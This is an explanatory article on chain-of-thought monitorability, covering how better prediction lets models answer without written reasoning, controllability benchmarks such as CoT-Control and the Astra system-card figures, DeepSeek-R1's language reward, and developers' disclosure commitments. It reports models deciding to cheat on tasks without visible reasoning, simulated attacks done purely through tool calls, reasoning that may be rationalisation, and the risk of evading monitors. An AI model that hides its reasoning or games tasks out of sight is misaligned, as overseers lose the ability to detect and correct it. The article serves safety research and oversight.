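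Better prediction plausibly helps a model answer without reasoning because much written text gives results without the working. An invoice shows a total but not the addition, so a network that predicts the total well must do the sum internally. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned model can do without a chain of thought. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to their models' time horizon without reasoning, as OpenAI has done. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A correlation across models can't isolate the effect of perplexity, since newer models also differ in size, data and design.

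OpenAI's researchers have stressed different causes. Gizmodo reported in September that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher there, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. The November study lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without text. Both could be right if architecture contributed little in Astra's case. If Korbak is right, avoiding recurrent depth would not be enough to preserve monitorability.

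### Why difficulty is a weak guarantee

Nothing in the model's design forces it to use its written reasoning. Developers have often relied instead on hard tasks to make the reasoning matter, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates the argument for doing so. That argument holds only while the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

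Let T₀ be a model's time horizon without reasoning and T₁ its horizon with reasoning. Roughly speaking, the model needs its written steps for a task of length t when

T₀ < t ≤ T₁

Suppose one model has a time horizon of 2 minutes without written reasoning and 1 hour with it, and its successor has horizons of 10 minutes and 10 hours (all four figures are invented). The range of tasks that need written reasoning has grown, so a benchmark made of ever harder problems might show no drop in dependence on the chain of thought. But the successor can do a five-minute task without written steps, which the earlier model could not.

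Many of the decisions a monitor looks for take little thought. It takes a person seconds to choose to copy a professor's guess or return a lookup table, and the choice gets no harder as models improve. A model that needs thousands of tokens to write a program might therefore decide to cheat on it without using any. OpenAI similarly took the lack of evidence of steganography in the Astra tests as a sign that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

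In Astra's tests, some successful simulated attacks run at the highest reasoning settings also consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning to read. This is according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, which draws on the model's system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests).

A model with a high T₀ might be able to ignore the reasoning it writes, though a high T₀ does not show that it does. This makes enforcement more attractive, because a bottleneck does not depend on the task being hard. Once the question is deleted, even a highly capable model has nothing to work from unless it has written something.

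Enforcement would also guarantee less in such a model. With a larger T₀, the model can settle more answers before it writes the first word of C, so C could more often be a rationalisation.

A bottleneck is harder to apply to an agent than to short exam questions, because an agent's "question" includes files, earlier tool results and instructions from several people, and its "answer" may be a command that has to reproduce a file name exactly. Either the agent's reasoning would have to restate every such detail, or the developer would have to leave part of the context visible, as Wang and colleagues did with multiple-choice options. The accuracy losses in small models are little help in predicting how much either choice would reduce an agent's performance.

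### Control over the reasoning text

The November study's other proxy, controllability, has a longer public record. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

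The 13 models tested were bad at following instructions, such as avoiding a word, in their reasoning, with scores from 0.1% to at most 15.4% for current frontier models. (The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI may not have counted as current.) They did much better in their final output, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

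Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. In the open model OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time, but called the test an early warning and did not know whether the low scores would last.

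They did not last long. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express gives these scores from the Astra system card:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

The three figures cover chains of similar length, so shorter reasoning can't explain the rise. The Decoder reports 0.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that figure is not directly comparable because it applies to chains of 10,000 characters, or perhaps 2,500 tokens.

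The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, whereas the tenfold fall in the March result came from one model with 7 billion parameters, trained, judging by its name, on maths problems. The difference in training tasks may explain the apparent conflict. Rewards for correct maths answers give a model no reason to follow instructions about its wording. Reinforcement learning for a commercial model covers many kinds of task, some of which may teach it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning. This explanation is a guess, but the two results together rule out any general rule that reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to control. They also give reason not to assume that a result from one small model will hold in production.

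Inc. Russia reports that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors, and the researchers treat both proxies as indirect. A highly controllable model can still depend on its reasoning, since it can write in lowercase and use every step. Control matters when answers must depend on the chain of thought because many different texts lead to the same answer. A model with more control could produce the text that looks best to a reader and still get its answer from it, whereas a model with little control writes whatever it needs to solve the problem.

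### A reward for reasoning in one language

DeepSeek-AI reported that rewarding a property of the reasoning text slightly reduced its model's performance. This is the closest any of these developers comes to reporting an accuracy loss from a bottleneck. The first version of the model often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for DeepSeek-R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. If the target was English, a chain with 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9. The company kept the reward because it made the reasoning more readable.

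R1's language-consistency reward does not measure whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. It gives full marks to a chain written entirely in English even if the model took its answer straight from the question, and it penalizes switching between English and Chinese in steps that were essential. Readable reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer, as R1's often did in Anthropic's 2025 hint tests. The slight loss in performance from this reward therefore doesn't show how much performance would be lost by making R1's answers depend on its reasoning.

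*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* separates legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A chain could have both properties and still not affect the model's answer.

Making reasoning easier to monitor can also take more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Inc. Russia notes that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is then easier to monitor but more expensive to run. A company that answers millions of requests has a commercial reason to prefer the shorter reasoning. The accuracy comparisons that most of the small-model studies report would not show this extra computation.

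### What developers have been asked to weigh

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper published in July 2025 by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, called the ability to read models' reasoning a fragile opportunity. It recommended that developers of frontier models consider how their development decisions, including choices such as recurrent depth, affect monitorability, and that they invest in monitoring alongside other safety methods. It did not tell developers to accept any particular trade-off to preserve monitorability.

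Later proposals mostly concern measurement. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish standardised evaluations. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the reporting that the 2025 paper requested becomes a filing to the AI Office under an EU code of practice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, two for the quality of the reasoning and two for how well monitoring works. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

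OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the Astra system card, OpenAI also promises not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the card does not define the limit. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Outside testing gives some reason for urgency. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

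OpenAI aims not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less informative. It has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chain of thought when training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Rewards such as CIR, ReMUL and CRoS score the reasoning, so a developer that followed this policy strictly could not use them. CoT Gradient and masking would fit the policy better because they don't change the reward, but they still put indirect pressure on the reasoning by training the model to write reasoning that its answer depends on.
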